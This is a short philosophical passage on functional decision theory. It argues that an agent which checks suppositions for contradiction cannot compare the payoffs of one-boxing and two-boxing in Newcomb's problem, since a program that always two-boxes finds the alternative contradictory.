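Even a perfect check for contradictions would not compare the payoffs of the two acts. Functional decision theory can't recommend an act without the payoff of two-boxing. The discarded supposition that the program two-boxes can't provide that payoff, because every payoff follows from a contradiction. If a program took both boxes in every situation, the only supposition free of contradiction would be that it takes both. The method would therefore select two-boxing, even though the program never considered what it would get by taking one box.
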